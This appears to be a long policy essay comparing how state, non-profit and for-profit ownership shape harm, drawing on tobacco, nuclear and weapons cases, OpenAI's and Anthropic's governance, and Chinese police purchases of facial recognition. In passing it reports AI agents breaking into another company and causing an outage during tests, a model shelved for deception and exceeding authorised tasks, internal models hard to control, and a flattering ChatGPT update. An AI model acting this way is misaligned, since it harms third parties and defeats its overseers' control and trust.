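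Thailand shows that a government can own a tobacco company and still restrict smoking. The finance ministry ran the state monopoly, but the health ministry chaired the committee that made tobacco policy, and the law kept anyone with a conflict of interest off it. The government raised taxes and required plain packaging and graphic warnings. Between 2013 and 2022 the state company's sales fell by half. Some of its customers may have switched to Philip Morris, the other big seller in Thailand, but the whole market shrank too.

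When several former Soviet countries privatised their state tobacco companies in the 1990s without effective tobacco laws, smoking rose sharply. The private owners marketed cigarettes more aggressively and lobbied harder against restrictions. This suggests that a state tobacco company may do less harm than a private one partly because it is worse at business. The evidence is weaker than the evidence on alcohol because it comes from individual countries, many of which were changing in other ways at the same time.

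Scott Hogg, a doctor who has studied the subject, told The Examination that a government could use its control of the industry to improve health. The model would be the Nordic alcohol monopolies, which limit shops and opening hours and do not offer discounts. The government would need to instruct such a company to shrink, and its treasury would need to manage without the money.

American state lotteries show how hard that second condition is to meet. Forty-five states run lotteries, and many assign the proceeds to popular causes such as schools. The states advertise their lotteries even though poorer players tend to spend a larger share of their income on tickets than richer ones. In 1975 Congress exempted state lotteries from a federal ban on broadcasting lottery advertisements. Legislators who rely on the income have reason to want more players, even though the lottery's managers get no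 dividends.

The comparison with AI is closest for AI products that earn more when people use them compulsively. Cigarettes harm people who use them as the maker intended, whereas most uses of a chatbot are harmless or helpful. But a treasury that relied on AI profits, for instance through dividends from shares in the developers, would lose money if the government restricted a popular but harmful feature. Separating the roles, as Thailand does, would help because a health or consumer agency could set the rules without being responsible for the income.

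### Can a government punish itself?

Public owners can resist regulation even when they have no profits to protect. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private owners subject to the same American environmental laws. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Public and private owners in each industry provide similar services, which makes the comparison fairer than one between, say, a town incinerator and a private aluminium smelter.

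The table gives the average differences, from Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) and an LSE blog's summary of the study.

| Measure | Public owners compared with private owners |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking air-pollution rules | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals committing high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
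| Air-pollution violators receiving a fine | 20% less likely |
| Air-pollution violators receiving any punitive sanction | 1% less likely |
| Water utilities' health violations | 14% more |
| Water utilities breaking monitoring rules | 29% more likely |
| Water violators facing formal enforcement | 3% less likely |

Most of these gaps are small in absolute terms. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules in a given year, so a 9 percent difference is about one plant or hospital in a hundred. The gap in monitoring violations is better evidence about the owners, because a utility fails a monitoring standard when its staff do not take samples or report the results on time, while it can fail a health standard because its river is dirty.

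Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A private company can often pass the cost of cleaner equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or find the money elsewhere. Penalties also work less well on public agencies. A fine takes money from the public the regulator is supposed to protect, and a regulator can hardly close a city's only water supplier. They note that the Environmental Protection Agency could not threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

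A public agency may also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, wanted to build the Tellico Dam despite laws protecting the environment and endangered species. After the agency lost in court, Congress exempted the dam from those laws.

The study controls for facility size and for the income and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county, but public facilities may still have faced harder conditions in other ways. The researchers counted violations, not the resulting illness or pollution. An earlier analysis of water utilities concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro think its results are broadly consistent with theirs. Most of the public plants and utilities belonged to local governments, which state and federal regulators supervise from outside. A national AI laboratory might be even harder to discipline,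 because the regulator and the laboratory could both answer to the president.

Prisons are the main example in Hart and colleagues' theory of ownership, and Volokh (2002) argued that private prisons could be more accountable than public ones. Private guards lack the immunity that often protects public officials from claims for damages, and juries tend to award higher damages against companies than against governments. Companies also face pressure from investors. Esmor's share price fell from $20 to $7 after news of the riot at its detention centre in New Jersey.

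These advantages have not produced clearly better private prisons. In 2002 Volokh thought the best research gave reasons to be "cautiously pleased" with them, but in *Prison Accountability and Performance Measures* (2014) he concluded that decades of comparisons gave neither public nor private prisons a strong advantage on quality. Researchers often compared prisons with different kinds of inmates, and they counted guards or programmes instead of measuring violence, health and reoffending. Comparing public and private AI laboratories would be similarly difficult, since a laboratory can report how many safety tests it ran more easily than how safe its model is.

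The point about liability applies to AI. California has been able to sue OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and New Mexico has won a large award against Meta. If a federal laboratory had caused either kind of harm, the states would first have had to overcome the federal government's immunity from lawsuits.

### Nuclear plants after a sale

Nuclear power is an example of how private owners may behave under a strong outside regulator. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make more money.

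Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety did not suffer, and may have improved, at reactors that utilities sold. She compared changes at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept, so national trends would not distort the result. The reactors with new owners had fewer fires and fewer unplanned power changes, which indicate that something has gone wrong. Regulators took fewer serious enforcement actions against them, and workers received less radiation. This happened while the reactors were producing considerably more electricity.

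Her explanation is that a reactor, once built, earns a lot because it costs little to run, so its owner loses a lot of money if a safety incident shuts it for months. The old utilities may have cared less about such losses because regulators let them recover their costs from customers.

Accidents are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe directly. Lei and Tsai later replicated the study and raised several issues with it, and Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. The study also mainly compares two ways of earning money from a reactor, so it does not show that private owners are safer than states.

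Hausman says the result depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without that regulator, owners would have too little incentive to operate safely, because the law limits what they must pay after a catastrophe. She also expects the incentive to weaken when a plant is about to close, since its owner has less future profit to protect.

Frontier AI developers do not yet face the same pressure. The US government briefly restricted access to Fable 5, but its pre-release testing of models is voluntary. OpenAI restarted its tests within days of the server outage its agents caused in July. If a regulator could have halted those tests for months, OpenAI would have had a strong financial reason to find out first what its agents were doing.

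### Weapons programmes without outsiders

The American government owned its nuclear weapons plants and set their production targets, while private contractors operated them for a fee. For decades the Atomic Energy Commission both made the weapons and judged the safety of its own plants. In 1974 Congress split up the commission and gave civilian reactors an independent regulator, but the weapons plants went to another federal agency, and later to the Department of Energy, which continued largely to supervise itself.

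Reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium for more than 40 years. The site still has 177 underground tanks built to hold radioactive waste, and many have leaked. In December 1949 the operators deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air as part of a secret experiment. People living downwind did not find out until 1986.

Outsiders gained some power over the weapons sites. In 1984 a federal court ruled that hazardous-waste law applied to a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In 1989 the FBI raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, and the contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Congress made clear in 1992 that states could fine federal sites for breaking hazardous-waste rules. By then most of the damage had been done, and the clean-up will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

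The contractors earned fees, so some profit was involved, but these plants did not have to win customers. The government, which owned the plants, was still under race pressure. It wanted plutonium quickly because it feared the Soviet Union, and secrecy kept the neighbours from objecting.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. It then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so other governments could not easily check whether the Soviet Union was complying.

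In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the local Communist Party leader at the time of the leak and by then Russia's president, acknowledged that the military had been responsible. No Soviet newspaper, court or regulator had been free to establish this.

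The leak was an accident, but the programme was misuse by the owner, since the state wanted the weapons. A secret state AI laboratory could misuse AI in the same way by building tools for hacking or surveillance. Biopreparat had no ordinary customers who might notice a problem, whereas a government would probably want civilians to use at least some of its AI. But a private AI company can be secretive too. Outsiders had no way to learn of the messages among OpenAI's agents before the break-in at Hugging Face.

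### Money, punishment and secrecy

Setting the cases beside one another shows how poorly the label on the owner predicts the harm.

| Case | Does the owner need the revenue? | Can an independent body punish it? | Does it work in secret? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private equity nursing homes | Yes, and quickly | Partly | No | More deaths than under other for-profit owners |
| Nordic alcohol monopolies | Less than a private shop | Partly | No | Lower consumption |
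| China's tobacco monopoly | Yes | Hardly | Partly | Rising sales and weak restrictions |
| Thailand's tobacco monopoly | Yes | A separate committee sets the rules | No | Falling sales |
| Public power plants and water utilities | Only to cover costs | Yes, but with fewer fines | No | Slightly more violations |
| US reactors after their sale | Yes | Yes, by closing the plant | Partly | Safety no worse, perhaps better |
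| US nuclear weapons plants | No | Not for decades | Yes | Severe contamination |
| Soviet biological weapons | No | No | Yes | An illegal arsenal and a deadly leak |

The need for revenue explains the first three cases quite well. It doesn't explain the weapons programmes, which sold nothing and did the most damage, or the reactors, which became safer, if anything, when their owners had more to earn. In those cases the power of outsiders seems to have mattered more. The reactors' owners could lose a lot of money if a regulator shut the reactors down, while those running the weapons plants answered mainly to people who wanted more weapons.

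These are only eight cases, and other choices might have shown a less clear pattern. Secrecy is also hard to separate from the lack of punishment, because a regulator cannot act on what it does not know about. Weapons are dangerous by design, so Hanford would probably have polluted more than a nursing home under any owner. Comparing Hanford with the civilian reactors is more useful, because they used related technology in the same country under different supervision.

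Today's AI companies need revenue, face fairly weak regulators and keep much of their work secret. A non-profit that depended on subscriptions would be in the same position. A state agency with a secure budget would not need the revenue, but if it belonged to a defence ministry, it might be harder to punish and more secretive than the company it replaced. The hospital and alcohol studies would be a poor guide to how such an agency would behave, though a better guide to a civilian laboratory that published its safety tests and answered to an inspector who could shut down its computers.

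## What happened when AI laboratories were non-profits?

OpenAI was purely a non-profit for a little over three years, until it took on investors in 2019 because donations could not pay for enough computing power. Since then, investors, employees with shares and the company that supplied its computers have mostly prevailed when their interests conflicted with the non-profit's. Laboratories that stayed non-profit avoided this conflict, but none of them has built a frontier model.

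### From donations to investors

In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit research laboratory. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) argued that researchers who did not need to generate a financial return could concentrate on benefiting humanity. The laboratory would encourage them to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Donors committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

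OpenAI had badly underestimated the cost of computing. By March 2019 it had found that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and it expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). Musk had left the board a year earlier and stopped giving money. He had contributed about $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

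OpenAI could have remained a small research group, but its leaders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most work at least as well as people. They thought this required far more computing power, so the non-profit's own mission put pressure on it to grow before any investor had a claim on it.

Their solution was a for-profit subsidiary that the non-profit's board controlled. Most of the staff moved there. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and everything above the cap belonged to the non-profit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and if that stake were worth $3 billion, the non-profit would get the other $2 billion.

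OpenAI also tried to protect the board from its new investors' influence. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and only members without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The investors' paperwork opened with a large boxed warning that the mission came first.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year and more than $13 billion over time. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called the first billion petty cash compared with what OpenAI would need. The new investors soon affected what the laboratory did. In 2019 it planned to work only on new technology, not commercial products, but the next year it was selling access to its language model GPT-3 and keeping the model's inner workings secret. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also changed its rules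 so that the cap would rise over time.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive because it no longer trusted him to be candid. Four directors made the decision. One of them, Sutskever, had spent months gathering evidence of what he called a pattern of deception, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work for OpenAI.

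Altman was back within five days. Microsoft had offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that deal in doubt. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the computers that trained its models, so it could have rebuilt much of the laboratory elsewhere. The directors could legally have refused to reinstate Altman, but they might then have controlled a company with hardly any staff.

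Toner and McCauley left the board, but D'Angelo stayed and is still a director. Murray and Andhov conclude that commercial interests prevailed over the mechanism meant to hold OpenAI to its charter.

The employees who backed Altman had reasons besides money. The board gave them almost no explanation for his dismissal, and many were loyal to him. It is also unclear whether the dispute was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, found that it came from a breakdown of trust and not from concern about a product or the pace of development. The episode shows that the board could not remove a popular chief executive, but not what would have happened if the directors had tried to stop a particular model and had published convincing evidence that it was dangerous.

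OpenAI had promised in its charter to merge with a like-minded organisation, even at its own investors' expense, if this would avoid a competitive race. While Altman was out, the board reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined.

### What the attorneys general saved

OpenAI's next plan, in 2024, would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business altogether. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had power over this change because they represent the public in charity law. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the non-profit in charge, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

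Investors still got most of what they wanted. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) notes that the Japanese investment company SoftBank had reportedly made $22.5 billion of funding conditional on the restructuring. When OpenAI completed it in October 2025, the caps were removed and every investor received ordinary stock. In the example above, the investor with a $3 billion stake would now keep all of it.

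The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim on all returns above the caps in exchange for 26 percent of the company. Current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft received 47 percent. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A tenfold rise from the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion would make the company worth about $5 trillion, even if it issued no more stock.

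Microsoft, OpenAI's cloud supplier, also did well. Besides its stake and licence, it got a promise from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, although it lost its exclusive right to supply them, according to Fortune (2025).

In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained conditions, most of which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings and see its papers.

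Other conditions make it harder for the Foundation to lose control unnoticed. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or issue new stock that carries votes for directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, and must pay for the experts who review the change. A San Francisco court can settle disputes over the agreement.

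The conditions have gaps. The Foundation's board can still give up its controlling shares. Only one Foundation director besides Kolter had to be off the company's board within a year, so most of the Foundation's directors can continue to serve on both boards and supervise themselves. The company's own compliance officer helps train them to keep the two roles separate.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The safety committee had its powers before the restructuring. Those powers did not prevent the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, or the tests during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But this is weak evidence that the committee would never act, since even managers understood both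 problems late.

The Foundation's finances may be a bigger weakness than its overlapping directors. Its ability to fund good causes depends largely on OpenAI's share price. At the October 2025 valuation, each 1 percent rise in that price added $1.3 billion to the Foundation's wealth. OpenAI presents this link as an advantage because it aligns the Foundation's incentives with growth. But it also gives a director who wants to use the money to cure diseases a legitimate reason to dislike a long delay to a profitable model.

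### A question no court has answered

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a source of private wealth. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk asked the court to remove Altman, undo the restructuring and send up to $150 billion to charity (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

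The evidence most awkward for OpenAI was a November 2017 journal entry in which Brockman wrote that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to being a non-profit if it became a benefit corporation a few months later. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a non-profit forever. It also said that Musk had pushed in 2017 for a for-profit company that he would control, and had left when the others refused.

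After about two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide who was right. The law gave him three years to sue, and OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm and Microsoft's investment about five years before he did. Musk testified that he grasped the full extent of the change only in 2022. The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it in May 2026 and dismissed the claims.

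No court has decided whether OpenAI broke a charitable promise. Musk's lawsuit also left open whether a donor may sue over a non-profit's conversion. The conventional legal view is that only state authorities can enforce a charity's purpose, and California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit. If that view is right, a future conversion will depend on how hard one or two elected officials want to bargain with a large local employer. California's agreement with OpenAI includes a promise to keep the company's headquarters in the state, which has little to do with safety.

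OpenAI took the first formal step towards a stock listing three weeks after the verdict. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, quotes the analyst Nate Elliott, who thought the company had few other places to find the capital it needed. Altman had also cited the need for capital as his reason for expecting a listing, and OpenAI gave the same reason in 2019 for first taking investors.

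If OpenAI listed its shares on a stock market, the Foundation could keep formal control, because new shareholders can vote for directors only if the Foundation agrees. But OpenAI would have a public share price that fell whenever the safety committee delayed a product. Employees could also sell their shares more easily, which might reduce their financial stake in the next release or make it easier for the more cautious ones to leave.

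### Anthropic's trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a for-profit public benefit corporation. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to counterbalance the shareholders. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the aim is to have directors who can balance profit and public benefit when the company's decisions matter far beyond the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. They elect directors and have a right to advance notice of certain important decisions.

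The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. Lichtenberg lists one vacant seat and four trustees in office in October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and these careers support that view. A trustee with no background in AI would probably have to rely on Anthropic's staff to explain why a model was dangerous.

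The trust and the OpenAI Foundation have rather different powers.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it elects | All | Four of seven |
| Financial interest in the company | 26 percent in October 2025, plus a warrant | None |
| Power to halt a release | Yes, through its safety committee | Only through the directors it elects |
| Directors' duty on safety questions | Consider only the mission | Balance the mission, shareholders and people affected |
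| How it could lose control | By giving up its special shares, after notice to California | Founders and employees could together overrule it, on Mowshowitz's reading |

Anthropic's trustees are better insulated from the money, while OpenAI's Foundation has more direct power. Neither has both.

A trust with the right to elect most of a board can also lack a majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that on October 7, 2026, the trust had filled only three of its four seats on Anthropic's board. Shareholders had elected the other three directors, and the company's charter let the chief executive break a tie. Until the trust filled its last seat, Amodei could have decided any vote that set its three directors against the shareholders' three. The trust agreement was not public, so outsiders could not see how shareholders might dissolve the trust.

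The documents for Anthropic's November listing describe a company with a mission and very large expenses. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's governance structure novel and warns of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. One would expect this in a document meant to sell shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the public benefit duty might lead some investors to value the stock less, but it closed at $88.91 on November 20, above the offer price of $83.

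At that price, each co-founder's roughly 240 million shares were worth about $21 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would leave each with more than $4 billion. The pledge weakens their personal motive for profit, but they may still want the shares they plan to give away to be worth more, as the OpenAI Foundation's directors may with the foundation's holdings.

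The suppliers probably exert more pressure. According to Zinner, Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments, mostly for computing, due in the year after September 30. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and four quarters at that rate would not quite cover those commitments. The cash from the listing removes any immediate danger. But Anthropic's commitments total about $900 billion over a longer period, so its directors would find it very hard to choose several years of slow growth, no matter who elected them.

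Anthropic's trust has not had a public fight with the founders like the one at OpenAI in 2023, so nobody knows how one would end. OpenAI's employees decided that fight by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a special class of stock that lets them vote on a few limited matters but gives them no claim on profits. If Mowshowitz is right that employees and founders can together overrule the trust, Anthropic has given its employees a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used informally.

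### Do mission-bound companies hold back?

In the best early case, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began releasing Claude in 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and a chatbot of that quality was no longer unusual. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in what became an enormous market.

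But Google, an ordinary listed company, also held back a chatbot, LaMDA, partly because it feared for its reputation. OpenAI, which a non-profit controlled, released ChatGPT first, and ChatGPT's success pushed Google to rush out its own product. In this case, the profit-seeking company with an established business to protect was more cautious than the non-profit's subsidiary.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It offered the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. Anthropic lost sales by doing so, and the danger was real. The research group Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. On June 9, after a two-month delay, Anthropic launched Claude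 Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

OpenAI went further by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. It had planned to release the model in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

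This is better evidence of restraint than a promise in a charter, because OpenAI had a finished product, strong competitors and a need for revenue. But an ordinary company with good legal advice might have made the same decision for commercial reasons. Businesses do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company only two months earlier. The public explanation came from an OpenAI employee, so it is unclear whether the Foundation's committee played any part.

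A comparison of written safety policies gives a little more support to the mission-bound companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with only 34 percent. The median was 18 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, with 8 percent. Anthropic was the only developer to describe in detail an executive responsible for risk.

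Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies, not their conduct. Even on paper, most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, and several measured a model's risk relative to what competitors had already released. A developer with that kind of rule can relax its standards whenever a rival does. Anthropic's refusal to lift two limits on military use of Claude is firmer evidence that it will accept a commercial cost, though the refusal concerned a customer's conduct rather than the release of a model.

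Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that the current restraint is enough. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that many no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

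Most of these employees presumably own shares that would lose value if their employers stopped, so their doubts deserve some weight. Their doubts also show that withholding a model has limits. It prevents outside criminals from using the model, but the company can still misuse it or lose control of it, and fewer outsiders can see what is happening. Anthropic itself pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Neither company had announced that it would stop training stronger models.

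### Laboratories that stayed non-profit

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a non-profit in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It makes the Olmo language models and publishes their weights, training data and code. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met online and wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3. It became a formal non-profit in 2023.

Neither EleutherAI nor Ai2 has sold shares in a model or got users hooked on a chatbot to raise revenue. But neither could afford to train a frontier model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, whereas EleutherAI's largest model, from 2022, had 20 billion. Ai2 released Olmo models with up to 32 billion parameters in November 2025, almost a year after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model with 671 billion. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but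 the gap in money is also wide. In 2025 Ai2 won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia, to spend over five years. Anthropic's commitments for a single year are more than 400 times as large.

These laboratories still rely on companies for computers. Nvidia provided about half of Ai2's $152 million, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the chips for EleutherAI's largest model. But the suppliers did not become owners, and a laboratory that publishes everything has little left for a partner to take. EleutherAI later put more of its effort into studying how models work, because larger organisations were by then releasing their own models.

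Non-profit laboratories have been no better at preventing misuse by outsiders than companies that publish model weights. In 2023 the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails, whose seller had reportedly built it on an EleutherAI model. EleutherAI had no way to ban the seller because it had published the model's weights.

Ai2 and EleutherAI have made AI research easier to check, and they have probably done little commercial harm. They have not slowed the AI race, because the leading companies do not have to keep pace with them. A non-profit that wants to influence how frontier AI develops must persuade those companies or raise a great deal of money.

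### Did non-profit control fail, or did nobody try it properly?

People who think non-profit control failed can point to OpenAI's history. The non-profit's supporters designed its powers carefully, with capped returns, directors who held no shares and warnings in the investors' contracts. The caps are gone, and the directors lost the one public fight they started. This history fits well with the economic prediction that high profits undo non-profits. Even where OpenAI's non-profit kept its legal powers, it did not prevent serious mistakes.

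The opposing argument is that OpenAI stopped being a real test of non-profit ownership in 2019. From then on, the board supervised a business whose employees would become rich if it grew, whose largest investor ran its computers, and which needed more investors to cover its costs. Weissman's complaint that the non-profit never imposed its values can support this side too, since the non-profit's power can't have failed if nobody used it. On this view, a fair test would need a non-profit with its own money and computers, employees paid in salary instead of shares, and directors who supervised it full time.

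A non-profit laboratory would have trouble keeping its staff. Researchers who could earn tens of millions of dollars in shares at Anthropic or Meta would have to accept much less, and too few might stay for the laboratory to reach the frontier. Defenders of the non-profit form are right that OpenAI's board was in a weak position, but that was largely because frontier AI is so expensive. Another non-profit would face the same costs unless a law restrained its rivals or a government paid.

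The OpenAI Foundation could still partly test whether non-profit control reduces misuse. It controls the company through a special class of stock, separate from the ordinary shares that make up its wealth, so it appears able to sell many of the ordinary shares and keep the right to appoint every director. If it put the proceeds in other investments, it could pay for its own safety researchers and would lose less money if its committee stopped a release. It would still need enough employees willing to stay after the committee stopped one.

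## What have governments done with the AI they control or buy?

The best-documented government uses of AI are in policing, spying and war, where governments seek security or power rather than profit. Police in China bought more facial recognition after local unrest, and these purchases seem to have made later unrest less likely. In the United States, the Department of War blacklisted Anthropic for refusing two uses of Claude, then turned to the company's competitors. Private companies supplied the technology in both countries, so these cases are better evidence of what states want from AI than of how they would use it if they owned it.

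### Facial recognition after protests

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helps China's government keep political control, and whether the government's demand for the technology helps the companies that sell it.

The researchers combined several sets of records. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. From almost three million government contracts, they picked out 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One 2018 contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. They also collected the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

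A fast-growing city might have more protests and also buy more technology, without one causing the other. The researchers therefore compared each prefecture (usually a city and the area around it) with itself over time, after allowing for national trends and the local economy:

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + effects of the place, the quarter and the local economy

β was about 0.2 when unrest and purchases were measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the figures vary. This means that about 18 more incidents in a quarter led to roughly 0.7 more security contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest. They jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, as one would expect if the police were reacting to events.

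Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers used the weather to predict unrest. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy facial recognition. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures for the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. When the researchers used only the unrest that these combinations predicted, β rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

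That higher figure depends partly on how the method randomly splits the data. Across 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24. This still supports the conclusion that unrest leads to purchases, but the effect is probably closer to the original 0.2.

The police seem to have bought facial recognition to use it, not just to impress their superiors. They also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs.

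### Did the purchases reduce unrest?

Police buy facial recognition after unrest, so the places with the most of it also tend to have the most unrest, and a simple comparison could wrongly suggest that the technology causes protests. To avoid this, Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest varied with the weather that favoured it in prefectures with different amounts of police AI.

In a prefecture where the police had bought an average amount of AI, a one-unit increase in favourable weather raised unrest by about 0.92 units. Where they had bought one standard deviation more, it raised unrest by about 0.69 units, a quarter less. The reduction was at least half where the police had also bought many cameras, although cameras alone had no clear effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks had no clear effect either, which suggests that the reduction came from the police's use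 of AI rather than from a general advantage of places that adopt new technology.

This evidence is weaker than that on purchases. The weather is close to random, but the amount of AI that police own is not, and in two of the four versions of the test the result was statistically significant only by a loose standard. The measure of unrest also comes from news reports, and police who are good at preventing protests may also be good at preventing reports of them. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of incident. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

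### What the suppliers gained

The companies also benefited from contracts with security agencies in prefectures that had recently had above-median unrest. In the two years after its first such contract, a company produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of these were commercial products, such as a visual recognition system for shops. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

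A likely reason is that police contracts give companies access to huge collections of faces and videos, which they can use to improve other products. Contracts with other parts of the government helped less. But police contracts from calmer places seem to have helped commercial software almost as much, so working for the police benefits a company whether or not there has been unrest.

The number of products is a poor measure of their quality. The algorithm that sorted the products by type of customer was right only about 72 percent of the time, so the total is more reliable than the split between government and commercial software.

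These suppliers were companies, though the state has a controlling interest in at least one of them, the camera maker Hikvision. The government wanted political control and the companies wanted revenue and data, and these motives reinforced each other. Without the profit motive, some suppliers might have been less eager, but the police would still have wanted the technology. Nationalising the suppliers would have given the police more direct control of it.

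### How Beijing steers companies it does not own

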